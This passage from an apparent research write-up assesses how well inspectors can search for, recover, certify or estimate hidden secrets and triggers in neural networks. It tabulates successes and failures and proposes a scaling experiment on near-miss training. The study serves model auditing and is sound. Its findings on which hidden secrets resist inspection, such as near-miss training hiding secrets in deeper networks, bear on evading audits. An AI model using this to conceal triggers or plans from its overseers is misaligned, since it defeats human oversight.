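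The tests cover only single tokens and artificial inputs. A model that forms and carries out a harmful plan produces many tokens, each depending on the earlier ones, and nobody has shown that these methods work on such sequences.

### What the successes have in common

These experiments do not test whether an inspector can detect tampering, because nobody tampered with the weights after training. The table groups the results by the other tasks.

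| Task | Largely successful | Largely unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Accidental triggers in classifiers; secret strings after balanced training | Secret strings after near-miss training in deeper networks; passwords of two or three words |
| Recovery | Rare tokens; the algorithm for modular addition | Most secrets in three-layer networks; AlgZoo models with more than 32 parameters |
| Certification | Accuracy bounds for very small transformers | Proofs that are both short and tight |
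| Estimation | Rare single tokens in small models | Behaviour that spans many tokens (untested) |

Two of the experiments help explain the difference for search, because each changed one thing and kept the rest nearly the same. Near-miss training made the secrets in deeper networks much harder to find, even though the architectures and number of secrets stayed the same. In the audited language model, changing the search's target from the final answer to a probe took it from complete failure to almost complete success. In both cases, the search succeeded when a partly correct input scored better than a wrong one.

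Recovery seems easier when the inspector knows what form the content will take. Land and Bartolo knew that a missing token leaves an unusual embedding, and the wave patterns in the modular-addition network are easy to recognise once someone looks for them. This explanation is looser because it relies on comparing different networks and tasks. It also leaves open whether the AlgZoo models are unreadable or nobody has yet thought of the right form.

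The unsuccessful cases also don't show how the difficulty grows. An experimenter could test this by repeating the near-miss experiment with strings of 20, 22, 24 bits and so on, keeping the training the same, and measuring how much computation the best search needs at each length. Crawford and Auton measured the growth of DPLL's running time on random formulas this way. Up to about 30 bits, the experimenter can run the network on every string to be certain of the right answers. If the computation doubled with each extra bit, the best search would scale no better than guessing. Slower growth would mean that the search was getting some useful information from the network, even after near-miss training.
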